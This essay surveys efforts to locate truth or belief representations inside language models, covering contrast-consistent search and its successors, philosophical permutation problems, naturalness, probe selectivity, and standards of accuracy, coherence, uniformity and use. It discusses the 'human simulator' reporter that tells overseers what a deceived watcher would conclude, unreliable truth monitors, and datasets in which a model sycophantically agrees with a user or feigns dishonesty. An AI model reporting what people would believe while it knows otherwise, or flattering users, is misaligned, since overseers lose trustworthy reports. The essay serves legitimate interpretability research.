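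### What labels add

Labels add information that consistency alone does not provide. Marking "Paris is in France" as true is an instance of the disquotation principle, whereas the principles for negation and conjunction only relate statements to one another. Hänni similarly says that a search without labels looks for what the *coherence theory* of truth describes, a set of statements that fit together, while labelled examples add something from the *correspondence theory*, on which truths match the facts.

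Even a few labels exclude most unrelated features. A feature that agrees with truth on a random half of questions has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten labels. But if common belief agrees with truth on 99 questions in 100, a feature that tracks common belief has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of matching ten randomly chosen labels. To exclude it, researchers have to deliberately include questions on which common belief is wrong, and they have to know the correct answers.

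That requirement is the main reason to search without labels. People can label statements about cities as true or false, but if an AI system can tell that a proof or a piece of code is wrong when no human can, nobody can supply the label. When people do supply labels, their mistakes are trained into the probe. Farquhar and colleagues add that labels record what the researchers know, but the researchers want to find out what the network knows, and there is no agreed way to establish that independently.

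Hänni gives another reason for preferring few labels. If two or three simple relations are enough to find a concept in a network, the concept must already be natural for that network, since the search received so little information. A probe that needs thousands of labels is weaker evidence of this, because it may have learned the concept mostly from the labels. But a concept that is easy to find may still be the wrong one, as Alice's opinion was.

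A compromise is to use labels only where people are sure of the answers, and hope the resulting direction works on harder questions. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It avoids mistaken labels, but it depends on truth and its rivals differing in the easy cases, where they usually agree.

### Later searches

Researchers have since clarified why CCS succeeds when it does. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each loss in turn and tested the results on Llama-2-7b. On statements about cities, the full method was 99 per cent accurate. Accuracy was 98 per cent with only the confidence loss and 70 per cent with only the consistency loss.

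Their explanation is that consistency is too easy to satisfy. If the activations barely vary along a direction, every text scores about 0.5, so every pair adds up to 1. The confidence loss rules out such directions by favouring those along which the activations vary a lot. This fits what Farquhar and colleagues found, since directions with a lot of variation are prominent.

Schouten and Bloem therefore changed the principle. Opposite scores should count only in relation to how much the scores vary in general. One version of their method looks for the direction v, of length 1, that makes this sum as low as possible:

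(v·x₁⁺)(v·x₁⁻) + (v·x₂⁺)(v·x₂⁻) + … + (v·xₙ⁺)(v·xₙ⁻)

If the texts in a pair score 3 and −3, the pair contributes −9. If they score 0.1 and −0.1, it contributes −0.01, and if both score 3, it contributes 9. Standard algebra gives the exact answer, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. It also gives a complete ranking of directions, with a number (an *eigenvalue*) for how strongly the pairs contrast along each one.

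The ranking can reveal when the data contain more than one contrast. Where CCS worked reliably, one eigenvalue usually stood well above the others. In a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, two stood out. The top direction predicted the right answer only about half the time, and when Schouten and Bloem read the examples with extreme scores, they found that it tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The eigenvalues showed that there were two contrasts, but someone had to read the examples and compare them with known answers to tell which was which.

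*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced another successor, *internal coherence maximisation*, which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction. It looks for true-or-false labels that don't contradict each other and that a language model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, its labels were right 90.9 per cent of the time, against 63.0 for CCS. On solutions to school mathematics problems, the figures were 77.0 and 67.0 per cent. The CCS figures are the best across all layers. The method still relies on coherence, though, so a prominent and coherent set of labels that tracks something other than truth could also satisfy it.

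Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on less convenient data. The methods included CCS, PCA, probes trained on labels from easy questions, and a less compute-intensive variant of internal coherence maximisation. When they added a character's opinion to mathematics problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

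Their next test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy, so the rival, political leaning, was already in the data and didn't have to be planted. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. A monitor built this way might flag claims based on which party made them rather than whether they are accurate.

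They also mixed mathematics problems with political value judgments, which have no agreed answer, so a good method would give them middling scores. Every method without labels for this task scored the value judgments about as confidently as the mathematics problems, including some methods that ranked the mathematical solutions well.

Easy labels did best when the task was to recognise malicious computer commands after training on commands that were all, or nearly all, safe. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method gave a safe sequence a higher score than a malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained only on labelled comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters, and no other method without the right labels exceeded 0.75. The same approach scored only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion parameters. Combining easy labels with the CCS loss helped with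 these problems only sometimes.

Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had the right answers, which they withheld from the methods. Someone who uses a search to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice has no such answers, so the search could track the wrong feature for a long time before anyone found out.

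## When many internal states satisfy the same principles

A search can fully meet its specification and still find the wrong state, because several states may satisfy the same principles. Farquhar and colleagues proved, for example, that any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the losses used in contrast-consistent search. The problem is much older than neural networks. Philosophers raised it first against Bertrand Russell's account of physics, then against the idea that words have definite referents, and later against the kind of definition Lewis recommended.

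### Newman's objection to Russell

Russell held in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots are nothing like people. His objection is this:

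1. If Russell is right, all we know about the unperceived world is that some relation gives it a certain structure.
2. Any collection with the right number of members has that structure under some relation.
3. So all we know about the unperceived world is how many things it contains.

The second premise is easy to prove. Suppose we want four pebbles, p, q, r and s, to form a ring. We can define a relation that holds only between p and q, q and r, r and s, and s and p. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, the pebbles form a ring under this relation wherever they lie.

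Newman thought Russell would exclude too little by insisting on a real relation instead of an arbitrary list. Suppose we name four events a, α, β and γ, and want a to be related to each of the others, but none of the others to each other. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" fits, and it is more than a list. To exclude such trivial relations, Russell would have to treat importance as a basic ingredient of the world, which Newman thought absurd. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as being close together in a causal process. A claim about the world's structure under such a relation would be informative because it could be false.

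The objection therefore depends on how much of a theory we replace with variables. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. If we replace every nonlogical word, all that remains is a claim about how many things there are. If we instead take the theory to single out a particular structure, we know how things are related but not which things they are.

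If any function of a network's activations counts as a state and any list of pairs counts as a relation, then every network with enough different activations contains states related in the pattern of truth, belief and desire, even a network with random weights. Whether a network contains this pattern becomes an informative question when researchers specify the relation, for example by requiring that intervening on one state changes another.

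### Putnam and Smith on permutations

Hilary Putnam gave a related argument about language in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). A *permutation* is a rearrangement in which every object takes the place of exactly one object, possibly itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The only thing that fixes what our words refer to is that the right sentences must come out true.
2. For any interpretation that makes the right sentences true, permuting the objects gives another that makes the same sentences true.
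3. So nothing determines which of these interpretations is correct.

For example, suppose a permutation swaps Denver with a certain cherry and leaves everything else alone. "Denver" now refers to the cherry, and "city" now applies to the cherry and to every city except Denver, so "Denver is a city" is still true. In general, if π is the permutation, a name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate applies to π(a) exactly when it used to apply to a. These changes cancel out, so every sentence keeps its truth value. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, notes that "that puffin" could then refer to a small furry creature in orbit around Alpha Centauri.

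In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis accepted that the conclusion follows from the first premise, but he thought the conclusion so incredible that the premise had to be false. He inferred that something besides the truth of our sentences must constrain reference. Putnam had already objected that the proposal that words must be causally connected with their referents is "just more theory", because a permutation can reinterpret the words "causally connected" too. Lewis replied that the constraint requires the referents to *be* causally connected with the words, and that it isn't enough for the sentence "the referents are causally connected with the words" to come out true on some interpretation.

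Applied to networks, Putnam's argument mainly affects the question of what their states represent. Permuting what the states represent doesn't change the result of any intervention, so it doesn't make the states themselves harder to tell apart.

Michael Smith's *permutation problem* does affect the labelling question. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he raised it against definitions that replace a whole family of words at once, with colour words as his main example. We can put his argument like this:

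1. A definition of this kind identifies a colour by its relations to the other colours, and by whatever we can say about it without using colour words.
2. What we can say without colour words is much the same for every colour. Each is a property that things look to have, to normal people in good light.
3. The relations among the colours form a pattern that several colours can fit into in the same way.
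4. So the definition can't distinguish red from, say, yellow, although anyone who understands the words can.

Suppose, to simplify, that six colours form a circle in which each is most similar to its two neighbours. Once we replace their names with variables, we can start the circle at any of the six colours and go round in either direction, so twelve ways of assigning colours to the variables fit equally well. Adding that ripe tomatoes are red leaves two of the twelve, and adding that lemons are yellow leaves one. But someone could understand "red" without having heard of tomatoes, so Smith could fairly deny that the fact about tomatoes is part of its definition. He suspected that moral words might have the same problem.

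### What negation and conjunction leave open

Truth and falsity are themselves a simple case of this. Let v be a rule that marks each statement 1 or 0. The negation principle requires that v(not-p) = 1 − v(p). Now reverse every mark, so that w(p) = 1 − v(p). Then:

w(not-p) = 1 − v(not-p) = v(p) = 1 − w(p)

So w satisfies the negation principle whenever v does. If v marks the true statements, w marks the false ones, and we can't tell which is which however many negated statements we test.

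The conjunction principle, v(p and q) = v(p) × v(q), rules out w. If p is true and q is false, then w(p and q) = 1, but w(p) × w(q) = 0 × 1 = 0.

This works only because we already know which statements are conjunctions. The reversed marks follow the same rule for "or" as truth does for "and", since "p or q" is false just when p and q are both false. Suppose researchers found an operation inside a network that combines two statements, but didn't know whether it meant "and" or "or". Truth together with "and" would fit the operation just as well as falsity together with "or". With written statements we can tell which interpretation is right, because the word "and" is one of the old terms.

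Even so, every consistent way of marking the basic statements true or false satisfies both principles. For 1,000 independent statements there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such *valuations*, and one of them is "true in this story" if the story settles every question. Real stories leave some questions open. For example, neither "Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his back" nor its negation is true in the books. But a network that predicts text might fill such gaps, and "true in the completed story" would then satisfy both principles. Marking one basic statement correctly halves the number of remaining valuations, so 990 correct marks would still leave 1,024.

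### Why a perfect fit shows nothing

Perhaps most of these valuations don't correspond to any direction in the network, but they probably all do for the statements researchers have already tested.

Suppose researchers record the activations of 1,000 statements at a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Suppose also that the activations are in *general position*, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Now label each statement +1 or −1 in any way at all. A probe θ reproduces the labels exactly if:

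θ·x₁ = y₁, θ·x₂ = y₂, …, θ·x₁₀₀₀ = y₁₀₀₀

These are 1,000 linear equations with 4,096 unknowns. Because no activation is a weighted sum of the others, no equation can conflict with the rest, so there is a solution whatever the labels are. If X is the table with one activation in each row, and y is the list of labels, one solution is:

θ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

So one probe fits the correct labels perfectly, and another fits labels from a thousand coin tosses just as well. Even for the correct labels, the solutions fill a space of 4,096 − 1,000 = 3,096 dimensions, and they classify new statements differently. Somewhat more data doesn't remove the problem. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that with twice as many statements as dimensions, 8,192 here, a linear probe can still separate half of all possible labellings.

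Researchers therefore test probes on new statements, where a probe trained on labels assigned by coin toss should be right only about half the time. But if the new statements resemble the old ones, a probe can succeed by memorizing the old labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label, trained a probe to predict these labels, and compared its accuracy with that of a probe trained to predict real parts of speech. They called the difference *selectivity*. Some popular probes had low selectivity, so their success on parts of speech showed little about the network.

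To test truth probes, researchers could randomly label each city true or false and give that label to every statement about the city. If a type of probe scored 0.95 on truth and 0.90 on new statements with the random labels, most of its success on truth might come from memorizing cities. High selectivity, meaning a large gap between the two scores, would make that unlikely. The probe could still be tracking common belief instead of truth, since common belief also has a pattern that carries over to new statements.

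### The human simulator

Some rivals to truth agree with it on every statement that people can check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Everything would then look normal to people watching the screen, although the system's internal states would register the theft.

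To find out what information the system has, its owners train a second component, the *reporter*, to read those internal states and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. The reporter could learn either of two ways to answer. A *direct translator* reports whether the diamond is there. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the screen would conclude and reports that.

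In every training case that people judge correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answer, so training does not favor the translator. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator matches the labels better. When the thief uses the picture, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the simulator's is that it is safe.

Further principles about truth may not help. The simulator can apply negation and conjunction correctly, because a person deceived by the picture can still reason consistently. The owners could install a second camera and relabel the cases, but the reporter could then learn to simulate a person who watches both screens. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also consider penalising reporters that are complex or slow, in the hope that simulating a person requires a complex or slow reporter. Neither penalty is reliable, because if the system models the world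 in an unfamiliar way, translating its states into human terms might require a reporter that is even more complex or slower.

### Lewis's appeal to naturalness

Lewis thought the missing constraint on reference came from the things we refer to. From 1983 on, he called properties more *natural* if they mark real similarities between things rather than arbitrary groupings. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of negative charge, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. All else being equal, a word refers to the more natural of two candidates, which Lewis calls the more *eligible* one.

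In *Putnam's Paradox*, eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis ranks the class of silver things highest, followed by the metal things, the green things and then the "grue" things. Something is grue if, for example, it is green and we first examine it before 2030, or it is blue and we don't. Even the class of grue things is far more natural than most classes. Lewis also weighs eligibility against fit with how we use a word, so a word can have an unnatural referent if we use it that way, as philosophers do with "grue".

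Williams explains how Lewis measured naturalness. We begin with a language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties, which Lewis expected to be those of fundamental physics. The longer the shortest definition of a property in this language, the less natural the property is. We can write the trade-off as:

score(c) = fit(c) − λ × length(c)

where λ says how much naturalness matters. If two candidates fit equally well, the one with the shorter definition wins for any λ above zero. If λ is very large, a short definition can win despite a poor fit. Lewis said only that the terms of the trade are vague, and expected this to leave some reference indeterminate.

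This would rule out Putnam's permutations, because "every city except Denver, plus a certain cherry" takes longer to define than "city". It might also settle what the Newtonian word "mass" refers to. Field thought it referred partially to both proper mass and relativistic mass, but Williams suggests that we now take Newton to have been talking about proper mass, because proper mass is more physically interesting.

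But the length of a definition depends on the language. Williams repeats an example of Lewis's in which we invent a predicate F that means "is such that this whole physical theory is true". The theory then shrinks to "something is F". Lewis avoids this by requiring definitions to be written in terms of perfectly natural properties, but then even "cat" has an enormously long definition, and nobody can work out how long the definitions of "truth" or "harm" would be. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes the standard reading of Lewis, on which naturalness directly helps to fix what words mean. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis begins with language for the sake of argument, although he would have preferred to begin with thought.

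### Simple decoders and learned features

Interpretability researchers use measurable substitutes for naturalness. One is how simply we can read a property from a network's activations. A direction is a very simple way to read it, whereas a large probe can do much of the computation itself.

Requiring a direction excludes some candidates but doesn't leave just one. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, every probe was a direction, including the one for coin tosses. The requirement may also exclude too much, because networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Suppose one number h stores two nonnegative features, a and b, as h = a − b. If the two are rarely active together, the rule "take h if it is positive, and otherwise 0" nearly always gives a. No direction does as well, because a linear readout of a also changes whenever b does. Shi, Li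 and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that in a model of this kind every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each feature, while the rule with a cutoff misses almost none when the features are rare enough. Networks routinely apply such cutoffs, so they could use a feature that no linear probe reads well.

Another substitute, proposed by Hänni, is to consider only the features that the network has learned, but it is hard to know which ones those are. Researchers often judge the directions from a sparse autoencoder by whether a short description predicts when each is active. Such descriptions can score highly even on random structure, according to a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues that Joshi and colleagues cite. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which Korznikov and colleagues kept an autoencoder's directions close to their random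 starting points. That autoencoder scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common measures. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the direction it describes.

Another test is to train the same autoencoder twice. If it finds the network's own features, two runs that differ only in their random starting point (their *seed*) should find the same ones. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tried this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). Their autoencoders each learned about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30 per cent matched across seeds. There is more reason to think the matching directions belong to the network, although a rival property could recur just as reliably.

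Evidence about how a model uses its internal states can rule out more candidates. Fabien, a researcher at the auditing organisation SaferAI, looked for a gender direction in GPT-J, an older model whose activations also have 4,096 dimensions. He used pairs such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". For each candidate direction, he replaced one sentence's position along that direction with the other sentence's position and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match, for example from "pink" to "blue".

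Directions from ordinary probes did badly on this test, although the probes were trained to detect gender. A direction he optimised for the swap itself did well, and it also worked on harder sentences and on French ones, although the training sentences were all in English. At one layer, other methods did better the closer their directions were to this one, which he took as weak evidence for a single right answer. He later lost some confidence in the method, because it worked much worse on altered text from the internet, and removing the direction didn't consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests. Still, the experiment shows how a requirement about use can distinguish between directions when a probe's accuracy does not.

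### Concepts that different minds share

A candidate might also count as natural if other minds arrive at it independently. This idea, known as the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, would help explain how children learn words from so few examples. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* calculates how hard that would be if a word could mean anything. An image with n black or white dots allows 2ⁿ pictures, and a word could apply or not apply to each, so picking out one meaning would take 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers. For a million dots, that is vastly more answers than there are atoms in the known universe. Since children often need only one or a few examples, they must be choosing from a short list of possible meanings.

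The same essay gives conditions under which two learners would have matching lists. Suppose each sorts flowers into clusters by their measurements. The learners must make the same predictions about new data. Once they know a flower's cluster, knowing one of its measurements must not help them predict another. They must also be able to identify a flower's cluster even if they ignore any one measurement. Their clusters then correspond, apart from an error that shrinks as they meet the last two conditions more closely.

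The essay reports a small check in which about 150 irises were clustered twice by four measurements, from different starting points. A flower's cluster carried about 1.57 bits of information in each run, and knowing its cluster in one run left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other. The two runs largely agreed, but both used the same data and the same four measurements. The essay acknowledges that a fuller theory would have to explain why two minds choose the same measurements.

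When we apply the conditions to truth, they don't always pick out the facts. Suppose twenty newspapers report a battle. If their reporters worked independently, the battle explains why the reports agree. But if the other nineteen papers copied the first, the first paper's version explains the agreement, and a learner that looks for what the reports share will find that version even if it is wrong.

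Large networks offer a more realistic test. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews evidence that separately trained systems arrange their representations in similar ways. If we train the same language system twice from different random starts, the list of numbers that represents "cat" will differ, but a simple transformation maps one set of lists onto the other. "Cat" keeps the same relations to other words, such as being closer to "kitten" than to "truck".

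Schnaus and colleagues tried to match ten kinds of image with ten words, using only the similarities among the images and the similarities among the words. They checked all 3,628,800 possible pairings and, in the best cases, found the correct one. So the similarities among real things can be irregular enough to exclude every permutation but one, unlike those among the six colours in a perfect circle. This doesn't refute Newman, because the researchers specified in advance which relation to compare. On a larger task, matching without any paired examples labelled 51.1 per cent of images correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

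Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such similarities grow with scale because all capable models approach a single accurate picture of reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between models doesn't show what either model represents. They also report that larger models offer more opportunities for chance resemblances. When Gröger and colleagues controlled for this in 2026, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, though some similarity remained at a more local level.

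Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure but reject Huh's explanation. The data all come from people, who have similar brains and live on one planet, so models may converge on how humans see things. We therefore can't use convergence to distinguish a state that tracks truth from a human simulator. For example, ten networks trained on the same books could all develop a state for what most authors believed.

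### Natural for the network, or for us

What is natural for a network often seems natural to people too. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study in which people and two AI models made 4.7 million judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out. The dimensions that explained the models' choices, such as "animal-related", closely matched the human ones and aligned strongly with activity in brain areas that respond to particular categories, such as faces. The match was much weaker in some other comparisons with the brain. In one study of people listening to stories, the correlation between similarities in brain signals and in a language model was only about 0.09.

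The match between human concepts and a network's is most doubtful where a concept serves different purposes for each. Text prediction rewards a network for tracking what people will write, and a state that represents what writers believe may help with this more often than one that represents what is true. Where the two differ, the more natural concept could be belief for the network but truth for us. A network may also have concepts for which people have no word.

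Lewis's measure and the network's can favour different answers in the vault case. "The diamond is in the vault" has a shorter definition than "a person watching the screen would conclude that the diamond is in the vault", because the second also requires definitions of people, screens and conclusions. If a state fits both about equally well, Lewis's constraint favours interpreting it as about the diamond. But a network that has learned from a great deal of human writing may already have a single state that tracks what people would conclude, while its information about the diamond is spread over many states. A search for the simplest readout would then find the human simulator.

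## Truth: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

If the simplest readout can be a human simulator, simplicity is not enough to justify labelling a state "truth". In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use are standards for belief, not for truth itself. At best, some state in a network marks sentences as true or false, and it will mark some of them wrongly. A state meets the use standard if the network uses these marks to produce its output. Each standard comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein call a state *belief-like* if it does well enough on all four. They accept that perhaps no state in any network does, and in that case they see little point in talking about the network's beliefs.

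Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model trained only to predict text could still learn to track truth. They say that critics who rule this out confuse what training rewards with how a network achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth about some things helped them do so. Ravfogel and colleagues found something similar in a tiny text predictor they trained. It memorised individual facts within a few training steps, and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

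A network's marks could track any of three properties of a sentence. The sentence can be *true*. The network can *believe* it, which for now can mean that the network gives it as an answer unless something pushes it towards another. Or the sentence can be *true in context*, meaning that it is correct according to the story, the speaker or the instructions.

### Accuracy

A state is accurate if its marks are mostly right on questions where we would expect the network to have true beliefs. If the marks are degrees of confidence, they should be high for truths and low for falsehoods. We use this standard because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a system succeeds. If a state were usually wrong and the network did well anyway, something else would have to explain its success.

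Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it might be better philosophy to require reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, since whoever controls the training text could trick a network into believing almost anything. Their accuracy requirement is still a principle about belief, but they chose truth partly because it is easier for an interpreter to check. Nobody can say which falsehoods a network ought to believe after processing most of the good text on the internet.

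The test compares the marks with known answers, so it only works on settled questions. We can't use it on "humans have free will" or "most people won't benefit from taking multivitamins", although we might well want to know whether a network represents them as true. On settled questions, other interpretations of the marks, such as "accepted by the scientific community", fit as well as "true", so accuracy isn't enough to show that the marks represent truth.

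High accuracy on one set of statements doesn't establish that a probe tracks truth. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to classify statements such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false from a language model's activations, and the networks reached high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they tested probes on negated versions of a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes may have tracked something like whether the words in a sentence belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do even in "Paris is not the capital of France".

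### Coherence

Coherence requires the marks to fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite marks, and degrees of confidence should roughly obey the laws of probability. Two sentences that describe the same situation, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", should get the same mark. If the method for reading the state works on the parts of a compound sentence, it should also work on the whole sentence.

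Theories of rational belief usually require some form of coherence. There is also a practical reason to require it: if a probe gave different readings for "seven is larger than two" and "two is smaller than seven", we wouldn't know which belief to attribute to the network.

We can test for coherence without knowing which statements are true, as with the statement about Caesar's hairs. But coherence alone is too weak to identify truth, since contrast-consistent search showed that many properties besides truth are coherent.

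How coherent the best-known truth directions are depends on the test. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's view that earlier failures on negation were due to the probes, because some models may have no consistent truth direction to find. It reports that probes generalise well across logical transformations in models that do have one.

Truth probes do worse on statements that require longer inferences. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* describes tests on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are *ranking scores*, which measure how often a true statement gets a higher score than a false one (0.5 is chance). A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country began to do worse with lists of three cities, and scored only 0.57 with lists of five. A probe trained directly on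 the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

There is also some evidence against coherence under rewording. Haller and colleagues (2025) corrupted the wording of statements and found that truth probes were more fragile than researchers had assumed.

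### Uniformity

A state is uniform if we can read it the same way whatever the subject. A direction that marks truth for sentences about numbers but not for sentences about cities isn't uniform. A direction also isn't uniform if it separates true from false sentences on both subjects, but the true sentences about numbers are at the opposite end from the true sentences about cities.

Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make the state useful to us. If we can read a state the same way everywhere, we can use it on questions whose answers we don't know. They say a network that tracked truth with a different state for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but we couldn't read them systematically. Whether a network counts as uniform therefore depends on our methods. Suppose the truth of simple sentences appears in early layers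 and the truth of complex ones in later layers. A researcher who only knows how to probe one layer would find this disorderly, but with a theory of which layer to check, the same network would count as highly uniform.

One can test for uniformity by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another. This isn't enough by itself to show that the probe tracks truth, since a probe that tracks common belief would also carry over between subjects.

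Marks and Tegmark built sets of statements for this kind of test, including sets about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Their results were mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the direction from false to true for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two directions were the same. For statements about cities and their negations, the directions were also opposite in the smaller model's early layers, but they were at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that.

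In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions instead of one. Along one of them, which we can call g, true statements separate from false ones however they are worded. Along the other, q, the order reverses when the statement contains a "not". We can write the part of an activation that depends on truth as:

x = τg + τpq

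Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If we train a probe only on affirmative statements, p is always +1, so the probe finds the direction g + q. On a negated statement its score is then:

(g + q) · τ(g − q) = τ(|g|² − |q|²)

The probe works on negations if g is longer than q, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and gets the negations backwards if q is longer. This would explain all three patterns that Marks and Tegmark saw with cities.

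*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports that the relative importance of q and g changes from layer to layer. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, q explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, and g about 0.1. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers g explained more than q. As the formula predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 had a ranking score of almost 0 on negated ones, but by the middle layers such probes did well. The two-direction account seems to describe a stage in the computation rather than how the network stores its conclusions.

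The broadest test of uniformity is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which used Llama 3.3 70B and statements covering five kinds of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. Within each kind, probes had ranking scores above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four. These results are much better than earlier work on negation would suggest.

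Probes trained on ordinary statements failed on two datasets where social pressure affects what the model says, scoring about 0.55. In one, the model had changed its answers to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. But a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that narrow training fails to find them.

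I think this last step needs care. Suppose the truth of statements about cities varies only along one direction, u, and the truth of statements about numbers only along another, v, at right angles to it. A probe for u + v will sort both kinds perfectly, even though they share no truth direction in the network. Ying and colleagues do have other evidence. They removed several general directions from the activations and could still find narrow ones, which worked for one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest. So the network seems to contain both general and narrow directions.

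The angle between two directions is a poor guide to how well probes transfer. In an activation space with 8,192 dimensions, the data varied along fewer than 100, so two directions could differ greatly and still rank statements the same way. The ordinary angle explained 56 per cent of the variation in transfer, while a measure that gave more weight to dimensions in which the data varied explained 98 per cent. This matters for another result in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. The large angle may not mean that uniformity failed, because the instruction also improved transfer in some cases. With it, probes trained on two-step arithmetic had an average ranking score of 0.96 on facts about cities.

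### Use

The last standard is that the network should use the state as one would use a belief. Like coherence, this is a principle about belief, since a state that never affected anything the network did would hardly be a belief. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that such unused states are possible. Two groups of inputs can be perfectly separable at one layer even if a later layer maps them all to the same point.

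Researchers can test for use by changing an internal state and seeing how the model's output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and the model now recommends the newspaper, the state seems to be working as a belief. But we often can't say in advance what the right change would be, since having more true beliefs would help a model whether it is trying to inform people or deceive them.

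Use is insufficient because every state on the way to an output affects the output. Marks and Tegmark gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced activations one at a time with those from the same text about Toronto. Replacements affected the output in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The activations at the end of the prompt had a strong influence, but they already encoded the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", so they were the answer itself rather than a belief behind it.

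For their main interventions, Marks and Tegmark therefore used the end of the statement. They measured success on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does real truths, or the reverse. The statements they tested were all about the meanings of Spanish words. These are some of the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| How they found the direction | False to true | True to false |
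|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Logistic regression, the same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The top two directions were about equally accurate at classifying the Spanish statements, but one had about twice the effect of the other, so we can't infer much about use from accuracy. The direction in the bottom row came from probes for likely text. Such probes did worse than chance on negated statements, yet this direction still made the model treat many false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish statements. If so, the experiment shows that something at that point affects the answer, but doesn't clearly show that it is truth.

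Later work has weakened the case for use in one respect. When Ying and colleagues intervened along directions specific to one kind of statement, the model became more confident in correct answers, but intervening along their general direction slightly reduced the model's performance. The direction that best satisfies uniformity may therefore be one that the network hardly uses.

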